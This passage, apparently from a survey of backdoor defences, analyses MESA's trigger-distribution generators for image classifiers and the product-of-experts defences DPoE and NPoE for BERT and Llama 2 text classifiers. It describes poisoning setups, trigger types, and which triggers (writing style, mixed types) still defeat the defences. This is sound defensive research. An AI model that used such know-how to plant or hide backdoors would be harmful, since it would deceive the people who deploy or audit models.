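The score is the softmax probability that the model gives to the target class, averaged over images. The ASR is unsuitable because it only counts final answers. A small change to a patch usually leaves every answer the same, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow. The score and the ASR can differ considerably. If a patch makes the model give the target class a probability of 0.45 on every image and another class 0.55, the score is 0.45 but the ASR is zero. If the two probabilities are swapped, the score rises only to 0.55 but the ASR jumps to 100%. The two measures agree better at high thresholds, since an average probability above 0.9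 requires an ASR above 80%.

To keep the outputs in the set, they use a hinge loss, a penalty that applies only below the threshold. The complete loss for the submodel $G_i$ is

$$
L = \max\big(0,\; \beta_i - F(G_i(z))\big) \;-\; \alpha\, \hat{I}_{T_i},
$$

where $z$ is a batch of random numbers, $\hat{I}_{T_i}$ is an estimate that stands in for the entropy, and $\alpha$ sets its importance. With $\beta_i = 0.8$, a trigger that scores 0.6 costs 0.2, while triggers that score 0.81 and 0.99 both cost nothing. This is an important difference from ordinary trigger inversion, which keeps pushing towards the most effective pattern. Once a MESA generator is above its threshold, it can lower its loss only by producing more varied triggers.

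The balance depends on $\alpha$. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, a generator with too small an $\alpha$ produced only a few patterns, and one with too large an $\alpha$ produced many that no longer worked. They recommend values between 0.1 and 1.

The networks are small. For patches of three by three colour pixels, the generator maps 64 random numbers to 27 colour values through a hidden layer of 512 units. At each training step, it produces a batch of triggers, which are applied to a batch of clean images under the chosen application rule. The backdoored model, whose weights stay fixed, scores the resulting images. If the finished generator's average ASR is below its threshold, the defender treats the set as empty and drops that submodel.

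A conference reviewer of the paper by Qiao and colleagues worried that computation might grow in proportion to the number of triggers in the distribution. The algorithm never lists the triggers, so computation depends more directly on the number of generators and candidate target classes. Coverage is a fairer concern, because a generator could miss more areas of a larger trigger space.

Qiao and colleagues replace the evenly spaced thresholds with three hand-picked ones, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. They use either one submodel or all three with equal weights. The theorem's guarantee then no longer holds, because equal weights favour strong triggers, as in the example. Qiao and colleagues argue that a defence does not need an accurate copy of $f$.

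For patches with 27 colour values, an accurate copy of the distribution might even be unhelpful. Suppose that the set above each threshold is half as wide in every direction as the set above the next lower threshold. Its volume is smaller by a factor of $2^{27}$, or about 134 million. The correct weights would give almost all the weight to the generator with the lowest threshold, and a defender who drew a few thousand triggers would probably never see one from any other generator. Equal weights ensure that triggers of every strength appear.

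### Estimating mutual information

The remaining term in the loss, $\hat{I}_{T_i}$, is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the generator's random input $Z$ and the trigger $X = G(Z)$, it satisfies

$$
I(X;Z) = h(X) - h(X\mid Z),
$$

where $h(X \mid Z)$ is the entropy that remains in the trigger once the input is known. If a generator produces the same trigger for every input, the trigger reveals nothing about the input and the mutual information is zero. If different inputs lead to different triggers, it is positive.

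Computing mutual information directly would require the densities involved, which are unknown. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, train another neural network to estimate it from samples. This statistics network, $T$, receives a trigger and a random input and returns one number. It sees two kinds of pairs: a trigger with the input $z$ that produced it, and a trigger with an unrelated input $z'$. The estimate is

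$$
\hat{I}_T = \mathbb{E}\big[T(G(z), z)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(G(z), z')}\big].
$$

If the averages are exact, this expression is at most the true mutual information for any $T$. Training adjusts $T$ to maximize the expression, so that $T$ assigns high values to matching pairs and low values to unrelated ones.

For example, a generator might produce four different patterns equally often. The best statistics network then returns $\log 4$ when the pattern and the input match and a very large negative number when they do not. The first average is therefore $\log 4$. An unrelated input matches a quarter of the time, so the second average is $\frac{1}{4}\cdot 4 = 1$, and its logarithm is zero. The estimate is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. In general, *GILBO* (Alemi and Fischer, 2018) notes, mutual information is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinct outputs, and a value near zero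 is a sign that a generator has collapsed.

MESA trains the generator and the statistics network together. For this term, both are trained to increase the same estimate, whereas the two networks in a GAN have opposing objectives. The generator can increase the estimate by producing patterns that are easier to match with their inputs. This encourages variety, but the patterns may not cover the whole set evenly.

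The estimate is also biased because its formula takes the logarithm of an average over all the data, while each training step computes that average from only a small batch. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the resulting error in the gradients by keeping a running average over recent batches.

### The choice of g

The link $F = g(f)$ is closer to a convention than to a claim about backdoors, because a defender can measure $F$ on the model but nobody can measure $f$ separately to check the link. Once the defender has chosen an increasing $g$, the measured scores determine the density $f$.

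A different $g$ gives a different distribution for the same model. If density in the worked example is proportional to the square of the ASR, the ratio becomes 1:4:9 instead of 1:2:3. The strongest triggers then make up 41% of the total instead of 25%, and the weakest 23% instead of 42%. Neither distribution is more correct. The example's three thresholds are also too few for this $g$, because the mixture would have a ratio of 1:3:6 instead of 1:4:9. The proof guarantees a match only as the number of thresholds grows.

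The same reviewer called the link "somewhat idealistic" but accepted that it seems to hold reasonably well for backdoor triggers. The criticism would be serious if $f$ stood for how often attackers use each trigger. If an attacker uses a single pattern, all the mass of that distribution is at one point, which need not have the highest ASR, since inversion often finds patterns that work better. Density would then not increase with the ASR. A defender therefore cannot use MESA's output to infer which trigger an attacker probably used, even if every generator is perfect.

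### Entropy and the deterministic generator

The argument for replacing entropy with mutual information has a more serious gap. Qiao and colleagues reason that a generator is deterministic, so knowing its input leaves no uncertainty about the trigger. They set $h(X\mid Z) = 0$ and conclude that $I(X;Z) = h(X)$. Kumar and colleagues take the same step.

This is correct for quantities with separate, countable values, but not for continuous ones. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) explains the difference by dividing the range of outputs into bins of width $\Delta$. Once the input is known, the output falls into one particular bin, so the entropy of the binned value is indeed zero. To recover the differential entropy of a single continuous value, however, one must add $\log\Delta$ and let the bins shrink. The logarithm goes to minus infinity,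 and so

$$
h(X\mid Z) = -\infty, \qquad I(X;Z) = +\infty.
$$

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, point out this error in the derivation by Kumar and colleagues. If $h(X\mid Z)$ were some other finite constant, the error would be harmless, because a constant does not change which generator is best. But it is infinite, so the mutual information cannot distinguish a generator that fills its set from one that covers a tiny part of it.

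The mutual information is finite for some deterministic generators. Alemi and Fischer give the example of a generator that returns the sign of a random number. It has two possible outputs, and its mutual information is $\log 2$, or one bit. The value is finite here because the outputs are countable. Alemi and Fischer state that the mutual information is infinite only if the generator is also invertible, but a generator that takes two random numbers and returns the first is not invertible either, and it reveals that number to infinitely many digits. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that the mutual information is infinite whenever both quantities are continuous and one determines the other through a function on some open region. MESA's generator turns 64 continuous numbers into 27, so it is not invertible, but this result still applies as long as its outputs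 vary continuously in all 27 values.

Entropy and mutual information are not interchangeable. If every colour value in a generator's output moves halfway towards middle grey, the triggers occupy a much smaller region and their entropy falls by $27 \log 2$, or about 18.7, but the mutual information stays the same. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) restates the general theorem that a one-to-one transformation of either variable leaves their mutual information unchanged. MESA's theorem needs the generator with the largest entropy, which even a perfect estimator of mutual information would not find.

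In practice the estimator is far from perfect, which is probably why it helps. A statistics network of limited size, trained on limited data, cannot separate almost identical patterns. A generator has to make its patterns visibly different to raise the estimate, so the term still pushes the generator to spread them out, even though it does not measure the entropy.

Research on mutual information estimators supports this reading. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no method can guarantee, with high confidence, a lower bound that grows faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. Going from a thousand samples to a million only doubles that logarithm. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that the variance of estimators like the one in MESA can grow exponentially with the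 true mutual information. In tests by Foresti and colleagues with true values from 0 to 10, this type of estimator still failed at the high end.

These limits also explain why the correct weights can't be obtained. The weights depend on $e^{h}$, so an error of 1 in the entropy changes a weight by a factor of 2.7. Foresti and colleagues found that the estimator MESA uses had an average error of about 1.4 to 1.5 with 10,000 training samples, even when each of the two quantities was a single number. An error of that size in the entropy would change a weight more than fourfold.

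The theory itself is easy to repair. If the generator rounded its colours to the usual 256 levels, the outputs would be countable and the step by Qiao and colleagues would be correct. Rounding blocks the gradient, however, and the entropy could be as high as $27\log 256 \approx 150$, far more than the estimator can handle. Geng and colleagues instead add a little Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each output. For a trigger with $d$ values, this gives

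$$
h(X\mid Z) = \frac{d}{2}\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma^2\big),
$$

which is finite and does not depend on the generator. Maximising mutual information is then the same as maximising entropy, although the difficulty of estimating large values remains. Another of their methods avoids mutual information and calculates how far the generator stretches its input. It suits generators with no more inputs than outputs, whereas MESA's has 64 inputs and 27 outputs.

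Belghazi and colleagues had avoided the problem in their own work on GANs. They call mutual information a proxy for entropy and do not claim the two are equal. They also split the random input into a code and additional noise, and measure only how much the output reveals about the code. Because of the noise, the output can still vary once the code is known.

Experiments have given mixed results on how well such incentives work. Kumar and colleagues tested theirs on images of four stacked handwritten digits, which have 10,000 possible combinations. Their generator produced all 10,000, while a strong GAN produced 9,538. However, they had training images, and their score adapted to the generator during training. Geng and colleagues ran a test closer to MESA's situation, using simple data and a score fixed at the true log-density. Training the generator to match that score still led to clear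 mode collapse, with the generator missing some of the clusters.

MESA's own loss suggests that its incentive is weaker than true entropy would be. If the loss contained the exact entropy, the best generator would have the density

$$
p(x) \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,\beta_i - F(x))}{\alpha}\right).
$$

This density is uniform inside the set and falls off outside it. With $\beta_i = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a useless patch with a score of 0.1 would have $e^{-7}$, or about 1/1,100, of the density of a working patch. If useless patches outnumber working ones by much more than 1,100 to one, which is plausible in 27 dimensions, most of the generator's output would be useless. Yet Qiao and colleagues used these settings to get an average ASR of more than 94% for the true target class. Either working patches are more common than this ratio implies, or the estimated entropy term spreads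 the generator's output much less than the true entropy would. The known limits of the estimator make the second explanation more likely. If so, the weak estimate helps to keep the triggers effective, but the generator may also miss parts of its set.

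## What the submodels achieved on small image triggers

A generator that misses part of its set may still produce triggers good enough to repair a model. Qiao and colleagues tested this on 51 backdoored image classifiers. Repairs with MESA's triggers worked on all of them, while repairs with a single recovered trigger sometimes left the backdoor working on half of all images. One submodel did about as well as three, so mixing several submodels does not seem to explain the difference.

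### The 51 test triggers

The experiments started from ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10 to a clean accuracy of 95.0%. Qiao and colleagues planted a backdoor by fine-tuning the network for ten more passes through the 50,000 training images, with a poison rate of 1%. Each poisoned image had a randomly placed three-by-three trigger, and the target was always class 0. The original triggers had an average attack success rate of 98.7%, and clean accuracy did not fall.

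The defender used 8,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images to search for triggers and repair the model with MESA, and the other 2,000 to measure the result.

Testing every possible colour patch was infeasible, so the main experiments used only black and white pixels. Nine pixels with two options each give $2^9 = 512$ patterns. Qiao and colleagues treated two patterns as equivalent if a rotation, a flip, or a swap of black and white turns one into the other.

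Rotating and flipping a pattern produces up to eight versions, and swapping the colours doubles this to sixteen. Symmetrical patterns have fewer versions, so the number of distinct patterns is higher than 512 divided by 16, which is 32. An all-white square, for example, has only one other version, the all-black square. If rotated and flipped versions count as the same pattern, there are 102 patterns. No pattern can be rotated or flipped into its own inverse, because it would need equal numbers of black and white pixels, and there are nine pixels. Swapping colours therefore groups the 102 patterns into 51 pairs.

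The shortcut assumes that equivalent patterns are about equally hard to defend against. This is plausible for randomly placed patches, although a network can respond differently to a pattern and its rotated copy.

### Detection and repair

To find the target class, Qiao and colleagues ran MESA on all ten classes of each model, with a threshold of 0.8 and an entropy weight $\alpha$ of 0.1. In all 51 models, the average ASR was above 94.3% for the true target and below 5.8% for the other classes, so any cut-off between these values would have identified the target. The results for the 459 untargeted classes show that false alarms are unlikely for patches this small, but this is not quite the same as a test on clean models, because every model here had a backdoor.

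The repair was unlearning. Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned each model for ten epochs, again with a trigger on 1% of the images, but this time with the correct labels. That is about 80 triggered images per epoch, or 800 in total. They compared three sources of triggers:

- MESA's generators, with thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, used separately or together
- a single trigger from ordinary inversion, with ten separate attempts per model
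- the original trigger, which a real defender would not have.

With MESA, the ASR of the original trigger fell below 9.1% in all 51 models, regardless of threshold. A threshold of 0.9 worked best, with an average ASR of 3.4% and a maximum of 5.9%. Repairs with a single recovered trigger did about as well on some models but varied widely on others, with ASR after repair ranging from 2.4% to 51.4%.

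Repairs with the original trigger left an average ASR of 2.4%, compared with 3.4% after MESA's repair, so not knowing the trigger added only about one percentage point. Even 2.4% is higher than expected from a clean model, which would put about 0.6% of the other images in class 0 if its 5% of errors were spread evenly. Much of the ASR left after MESA's repair is therefore probably due to the short fine-tuning.

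The figures for the 0.9 threshold slightly overstate how well the defence would work in practice, because identifying the best threshold required testing the repaired models with the original trigger. A defender facing a real attack cannot do this, so the limit of 9.1% is a better guide to the worst case. The comparison of worst cases also somewhat favours MESA, because the single-trigger figure is the worst of 510 attempts, and more attempts are more likely to include a very bad one.

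A low ASR for the original trigger also doesn't show that the whole valid trigger distribution has stopped working. A stricter test would search the repaired model again for alternative triggers. Even with a low ASR, the model may still misclassify triggered images by assigning them to some third class. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) therefore measure recovery accuracy separately, as the share of triggered images that get their correct labels after a repair, and find that many defences do poorly on it.

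### Other settings, colours and classes

Qiao and colleagues also plotted how the two main settings, $\alpha$ and the threshold, affect the generated triggers, using a single original trigger. Of the values they tried for $\alpha$, 0 was too small and 10 too large, so they kept it at 0.1 while they varied the threshold. The triggers from the generator with a threshold of 0.9 mostly fell within the range of those from the 0.8 generator, which mostly fell within the range of those from the 0.5 generator. The theory requires this nesting, although the match was not perfect.

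These plots show that the approximations work roughly as intended for one trigger. The results for the three thresholds cover all 51 models, so they are stronger evidence that the repair works under different settings.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Qiao and colleagues objected that black-and-white triggers look unlike anything in CIFAR-10, and that class 0 may be easier or harder to attack than other classes. The meta-review accepted the paper and recommended more work on both points. Qiao and colleagues replied in their appendix that attackers usually choose unnatural patterns because these make the attack more effective. They added that random colours would almost never produce special cases such as a plain black square, which requires 27 zeros.

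Two smaller experiments each used ten triggers of random colours. One used CIFAR-10 with class 0 as the target. The other used CIFAR-100, with a randomly chosen target for each trigger and a generator four times as wide. The attack success rate after repair averaged about 2%, compared with about 4% for the black-and-white triggers. The patterns in the main experiments were therefore not unusually easy, and the method did not depend on class 0 being the target. However, twenty triggers are too few to rule out difficult cases.

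### Does the mixture matter?

MESA's theory is about combining submodels, but the experiments give little reason to think that combining them improves the repair. Qiao and colleagues write in their appendix that a mixture need not beat one submodel, because any single submodel may cover the original trigger. They found this for black-and-white triggers, for coloured ones and on CIFAR-100. They think the mixture is useful mainly because the defender does not have to choose a threshold. A threshold that is too high may produce triggers that cover too narrow a range to include the original, and one that is too low may spread them too thinly.

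The comparison between one submodel and three was not entirely even. With a single submodel, the repair draws new triggers at every training step, so it can use up to about 800 different patterns in total. With the mixture of three, it used only ten: four from the generator with a threshold of 0.9, three from the one at 0.8 and three from the one at 0.5. The mixture might have done better with as many triggers as the single submodel.

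Yet these ten triggers brought the ASR below 9.1% in every model. The main benefit therefore seems to come from using several different triggers, and a small number may be enough. Suppose the valid triggers form two equally large clusters, as they seemed to for the checkerboard, and a repair works only if it includes a trigger from the right cluster. A single random trigger would then miss that cluster half the time, while ten independent ones would all miss it only once in 1,024 repairs.

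If the variety of triggers is what matters, a defender may not need generators. Qiao and colleagues had ten triggers for each model from ordinary inversion, but ran a separate repair with each one. A single repair using all ten would have shown how much of the gain requires MESA. The generators would still have an advantage if ordinary inversion keeps finding triggers in the same cluster.

Work from the TrojAI programme provides some indirect evidence that varied trigger candidates can help without a staircase of thresholds, at least in detection. Reese and colleagues describe an image scanner that runs trigger inversion for several rounds, with a loss term that encourages candidates of different shapes and colours. The scanner has no staircase of thresholds, and removing the loss term made detection worse.

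Some of the improvement may not depend on recovered triggers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Isolate Trigger* that once the target class is known, unlearning with randomly generated images as triggers already reduces the ASR to below 30%. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model on clean images alone, and the ASR of a three-by-three corner trigger fell from 100% to 17%. But the same treatment left an ASR of 91% when the trigger was a black-and-white square in the centre of the image. Recovered triggers seem most valuable in such difficult cases, which is also where MESA had its largest advantage over a single trigger.

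### Limits of the comparison

For the single-trigger method in these experiments, Qiao and colleagues wrote a simplified version of Neural Cleanse. It kept MESA's framework but optimised the 27 colour values of one patch directly, without a generator or a mask. This makes it easier to see the benefit of modelling a distribution of triggers instead of a single pattern, but it does not show how MESA compares with the full Neural Cleanse.

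Qiao and colleagues also trained the generators for 50 epochs and the single patch for five, using different optimisers. Some of the variation in the single-trigger repairs may come from stopping the patch search too early.

Both methods were set up for a trigger that was a three-by-three block overwriting part of the image. Reviewers also worried that the defender might need to know where the attacker had randomly placed it. MESA doesn't need the location, because it tries its own triggers at random places during the search. It still needs the right size and application rule, and the experiments don't show what happens if either is wrong. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest adding a transparency value for each pixel, so that one generator could produce triggers of many shapes up to a maximum size.

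### Later tests

The closest replication is by Li and colleagues, who ran MESA's published code and changed only the amount of clean data, which they set to 5% of the training set. They tested a small network whose trigger was a three-by-three checkerboard in the bottom right corner of the image. Repair with MESA's triggers cut the ASR from 100% to 4.96%, and repair with the original trigger cut it to 3.91%, which agrees well with the 2019 results. Clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 81.2%, but fine-tuning without any triggers lowered it by the same amount, so the small dataset probably caused the drop.

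Li and colleagues also tried a clean-label attack. Unlearning with MESA's triggers left an ASR of 31%, and unlearning with the original trigger still left 25%, so most of the problem here was the unlearning rather than MESA's triggers. Li and colleagues' own method, which uses no triggers, reduced the ASR to 9%.

In *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022) found a larger difference between recovering a trigger and removing its effect. Their method, BAERASER, also recovers triggers with MESA, but then fine-tunes the model to make it less likely to predict the target class on triggered images. They compared it with MESA's original repair on ordinary poisoning and on two attacks, TrojanNN and IMC, whose triggers contain specially crafted noise.

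| Attack on CIFAR-10, with a 3×3 trigger | ASR before | After MESA's repair | After the other repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard (Li and colleagues) | 100% | 4.96% | 3.91% (original trigger) |
| Clean-label (Li and colleagues) | 99.2% | 31.2% | 25.2% (original trigger) |
| Ordinary poisoning (Liu and colleagues) | 98.8% | 9.5% | 8.0% (BAERASER) |
| TrojanNN (Liu and colleagues) | 99.7% | 58.2% | 8.7% (BAERASER) |
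| IMC (Liu and colleagues) | 100% | 63.7% | 12.6% (BAERASER) |

For ordinary poisoning, the two repairs differ little on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, MESA's repair left an ASR of 20%, compared with about 2% for BAERASER and the 2% that Qiao and colleagues found with their coloured triggers. For TrojanNN and IMC, MESA's original repair fails even though the triggers are no larger. The triggers MESA recovers can evidently still be useful there, because BAERASER obtains its triggers in much the same way. But the two methods do not handle the recovered triggers identically, so the change in unlearning may not explain the whole difference.

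A direct comparison by Sun and colleagues is much less favourable to MESA. They used MNIST's handwritten digits and a set of German traffic signs to test a version of MESA that includes BAERASER's changes. With a square trigger in the top right corner, this version identified 38% of the poisoned classes on MNIST and 19% on the traffic signs, compared with 99% and 70% for Neural Cleanse.

These results are hard to reconcile with the clean separation that Qiao and colleagues reported. On the traffic signs, the triggers that MESA recovered worked on 88% of images, compared with 71% for those from Neural Cleanse, so the weakness may lie in how this version decides which classes are suspicious rather than in the search itself. Sun and colleagues were also testing MESA as a competitor to their own method, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the 2019 detection figures carry over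 to other datasets and implementations.

In the largest benchmark of backdoor repairs, Dunnett and colleagues ran 122,236 experiments with sixteen methods. They left out MESA because, they said, the defender must know the target class and the trigger's approximate position and size. They are right about the size, but MESA's own procedure detects the target class, and the 2019 experiments did not need the position.

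Sun and colleagues' timings are relevant to the reviewers' worry that MESA would not scale beyond a small set of triggers. MESA took about 16 seconds per image on MNIST, 430 seconds on the traffic signs and 3,321 seconds on a face-recognition task with 83 people. Neural Cleanse also slowed down sharply, from 2.3 seconds on MNIST to 250 on the faces, so much of the increase comes from larger images, larger networks and more classes to search. MESA still took about seven times as long as Neural Cleanse on MNIST and thirteen times as long on the faces.

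## Submodels that each learn one type of trigger during training

MESA starts from a finished model, but a defender who trains the model can act before the backdoor forms, even without knowing which training examples carry a trigger. In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) train a small, weak model alongside the main one. The weak model learns the shortcut from trigger to label, so training does little to teach that shortcut to the main model. The defender then deploys only the main model.

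Deleting the poisoned examples before training would be simpler, but they can be hard to find. The BKI method looks for trigger words and discards the examples that contain them. In Liu and colleagues' tests on film reviews, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) of rare-word triggers to 14%, but triggers based on sentence structure still worked 94% of the time. Judging examples one at a time can also mislead. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to produce a backdoor alone, yet produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format.

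### Product of experts

The technique, called product of experts, multiplies the two models' predictions during training. Suppose that for some training example the main model gives the classes probabilities $p$ and the weak model gives them probabilities $b$. The combined prediction is

$$
\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + \beta \log b\big),
$$

which means that each class gets a probability proportional to $p_k\, b_k^{\beta}$. The number $\beta$ sets how much the weak model counts. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss of $\hat{p}$ and adjusts both models.

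With two classes, it is easy to see how this protects the main model. Let class 1 be the label in the training data, and let $s = \log(p_1/p_2)$ measure how strongly the main model prefers it. The gradient of the loss is then

$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = -(1-\hat{p}_1),
$$

so the main model learns from an example only to the extent that the combined prediction is still wrong.

Take a negative film review that carries a trigger and the false label "positive", and suppose the main model is undecided, with $p = (0.5, 0.5)$. The gradient shrinks as the weak model becomes more confident:

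| Weak model's probability for "positive" | $\beta$ | Combined probability | Size of the main model's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.988 | 0.012 |

Once the weak model gives the poisoned review's label a probability of 0.99, the review affects the main model only a fiftieth as much as before. On a clean review where the weak model gives every label the same probability, the combined prediction equals the main model's own, and the main model trains as usual. If the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, the gradient rises to 0.9, so the main model learns most from examples that the weak model gets wrong.

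The formula does not determine which model learns the trigger, since swapping $p$ and $b$ leaves the loss unchanged when $\beta = 1$. The method therefore depends on the weak model learning the trigger first and learning little else. Liu and colleagues encourage this by building the weak model from only the first few layers of the main model. They rely on earlier findings that networks learn backdoors more easily than the real task.

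### One weak model for every trigger

Poisoned examples also have wrong labels, which can lower clean accuracy even if the main model ignores the trigger. Liu and colleagues therefore add a step that reduces the effect of wrong labels, and call the full method denoised product of experts (DPoE). They tried four versions of this step. One of them, R-Drop, runs each example through the main model twice, with different neurons randomly switched off, and penalises differences between the predictions. On news articles with rare-word triggers, R-Drop raised clean accuracy from 89.8% to 94.9%.

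The defender still has to choose settings such as $\beta$ without any known triggered examples to test them on. After a trial run, Liu and colleagues collect likely triggered examples from the training data by picking those on which the weak model is very confident and the main model is not. With a good setting, the main model rarely predicts the given labels of these examples.

The experiments with DPoE used BERT, a language model from 2018, on film reviews, offensive posts and news articles. The triggers were rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure, and a mixture of all three. Without a defence, every attack success rate (ASR) was above 95%. DPoE with R-Drop reduced the ASR to between 1% and 13% for rare words and fixed sentences, 5% to 23% for sentence structure, and 6% to 13% for the mixture.

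The highest of these figures, 23%, is for film reviews rewritten to have the trigger's sentence structure. A model trained only on clean data assigned 25% of such reviews to the target class, so hardly any of the remaining ASR seems to come from the backdoor. On Llama 2, a much larger language model with 7 billion parameters, the ASR stayed below 20% in every test. The method is also safe to use on unpoisoned data, because clean accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training or slightly higher.

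### Keeping the trigger out of the main model

Even if the weak model learns the trigger first, the main model may learn it too. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on image classifiers, adding a shallow branch beside the main network and removing it after training. The shallow branch responded more strongly to triggers in the first few epochs, but by the end the main network had learned them too. Joint training alone left an average ASR of 91% over five attacks on CIFAR-10.

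Zhu and colleagues point out that BERT has learned a lot about language before it is trained on any poisoned data, so poisoned examples are separated from clean ones inside the network. In an image classifier trained from scratch, the two are mixed together. The image classifier was also trained for 200 epochs, compared with three for DPoE, which gave the main network far more time to learn the triggers too.

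They take a weighted average of the two predictions instead of multiplying them, so their result does not directly refute product of experts. Averaging protects the main network much less than multiplying does. In the two-class example with equal weights, a weak model that is 99% sure reduces the main network's gradient by only a third, from 0.25 to 0.17, whereas multiplication reduces it fiftyfold.

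Zhu and colleagues solve the problem with four extra loss terms that push the two branches towards different features and different predictions. This reduced the average ASR to 0.5% and kept clean accuracy around 89%. All four terms were necessary, since removing any one left the ASR of WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, above 80%.

An attacker who knows about the defence might design triggers that a shallow branch learns slowly. Zhu and colleagues tried this by optimising triggers against a copy of the network, but the attack success rate under their defence was 0.01%. The triggers were tailored to that copy and lost their advantage when training restarted from new random weights. Zhu and colleagues expect triggers with more complex meaning to be harder to contain.

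### A submodel for each type of trigger

One weak model may also be too simple for a mixture of triggers, since recognising a rare word and recognising a writing style require different features. Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, replace it with a group of four small trigger-only models and call the method nested product of experts (NPoE). A further small network, the gate, decides how much each of them counts for a given example. If $b^j$ is the prediction of the $j$-th trigger-only model and $g^j$ its weight, the group's output is

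$$
q = \sum_{j=1}^{4} g^j \log b^j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{4} g^j = 1,
$$

and $q$ takes the place of $\log b$ in the combined prediction:

$$
\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + \beta\, q\big).
$$

The gate matters because an uncertain submodel can dilute the prediction of a confident one. Suppose one submodel recognises the trigger and gives the target class a probability of 0.99, while a second gives it 0.5. With $\beta = 1$ and a main model that also gives the target class 0.5, the main model's gradient is 0.09 if the gate weights the submodels equally. If the gate gives the first submodel a weight of 0.9, the gradient falls to 0.016.

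Before the joint training, Graf and colleagues train each submodel to detect one of four types of trigger: rare words, fixed sentences, sentence structure or writing style. They take a small set of clean texts, insert a trigger of that type into some of them, and train the submodel to tell which texts contain it. The defender chooses these triggers, so they don't have to match the attacker's. During the joint training, the submodels and the gate continue to learn from the poisoned data.

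The tests used BERT again, with film reviews, offensive posts and questions to sort into six categories. Graf and colleagues also ran their own version of DPoE for comparison. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Trigger | Reviews, DPoE | Reviews, NPoE | Posts, DPoE | Posts, NPoE | Questions, DPoE | Questions, NPoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 9.3 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
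| Fixed sentence | 12.5 | 9.0 | 17.9 | 1.8 | 24.1 | 16.7 |
| Sentence structure | 90.6 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 87.2 | 4.2 |
| Writing style | 85.1 | 61.3 | 82.7 | 0.6 | 58.1 | 28.8 |
| First three mixed | 34.6 | 26.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 14.5 | 11.3 |
| All four mixed | 53.7 | 44.7 | 51.1 | 43.6 | 85.2 | 10.8 |

NPoE did better in every comparison, but it did not reliably stop writing-style triggers or the mixture of all four trigger types. On offensive posts, it reduced the attack success rate to below 2% for each type alone, but the rate for the mixture was 44%, so the difficulty there seems to come from handling the types together.

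The size of the improvement over DPoE is uncertain. On film reviews with the sentence-structure trigger, Liu and colleagues had reported an ASR of 23% for DPoE, whereas the later version reached 91%. For the mixture of three triggers on the same reviews, the original figure for DPoE was 13%, lower than NPoE's 26%. Two of the three researchers behind NPoE had also worked on DPoE, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the differences. The results may depend heavily on the settings, which the defender has to choose without knowing the triggers. Graf and colleagues name the large number of settings as the main limitation of NPoE.

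A mixture of triggers also makes it harder to choose the settings. If the submodels have learned only one of three triggers, the examples they flag will all contain that trigger, and the defence will look successful. Graf and colleagues therefore also check what share of the training data the submodels flag. An unusually low share compared with other settings suggests that the submodels have missed some of the triggers.

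### Dividing by strength and dividing by type

MESA, the method of Qiao and colleagues, divides one distribution among submodels by the strength of its triggers, so the sets they cover overlap. NPoE divides triggers by type, and types such as rare words and writing styles have little in common. Losing one submodel should therefore matter more in NPoE than in MESA.

MESA's submodels generate triggers, which the defender then uses to repair the model, whereas NPoE's are classifiers that learn to recognize the trigger during training but don't reconstruct it. NPoE therefore doesn't give the defender a trigger to use for checking other models.

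MESA requires a finished model, some clean inputs and a rule for applying a trigger to an input. It can search for a patch because there is a rule for placing one on an image, but it has no comparable way to search for a writing style. NPoE doesn't need such a rule for the attacker's trigger. It requires the training data, control over training, a small clean set and a list of likely trigger types, so someone who downloads a finished model cannot use NPoE.

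In both cases, the evidence that a group works better than a single submodel is weaker than the reasoning for it. MESA's mixture did not improve the repair, and some of DPoE's original results with one weak model are better than the group's.

### How far four known types can stand for the rest

Because the defender's practice triggers differ from the attacker's, the NPoE experiments test whether a submodel can recognise a new trigger of a familiar type. Graf and colleagues report no test in which the attacker used a type missing from the practice triggers. When they excluded style, they excluded it from both the practice triggers and the attack.

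The closest evidence comes from runs in which Graf and colleagues skipped the preparation. The attack success rate (ASR) of the style trigger rose on all three tasks, from 61% to 81% on reviews, from below 1% to 49% on posts, and from 29% to 58% on questions. The ASR of the sentence-structure trigger rose from 4% to almost 100% on questions but fell from 40% to 13% on reviews. Graf and colleagues suggest that knowledge of one trigger transfers unevenly to others of the same type.

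The submodels continue to learn during the joint training, so they can still catch an unlisted type of trigger, but the defender cannot count on it. *CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a trigger that none of the four types describes well, a paragraph with a particular structure that combines several languages.

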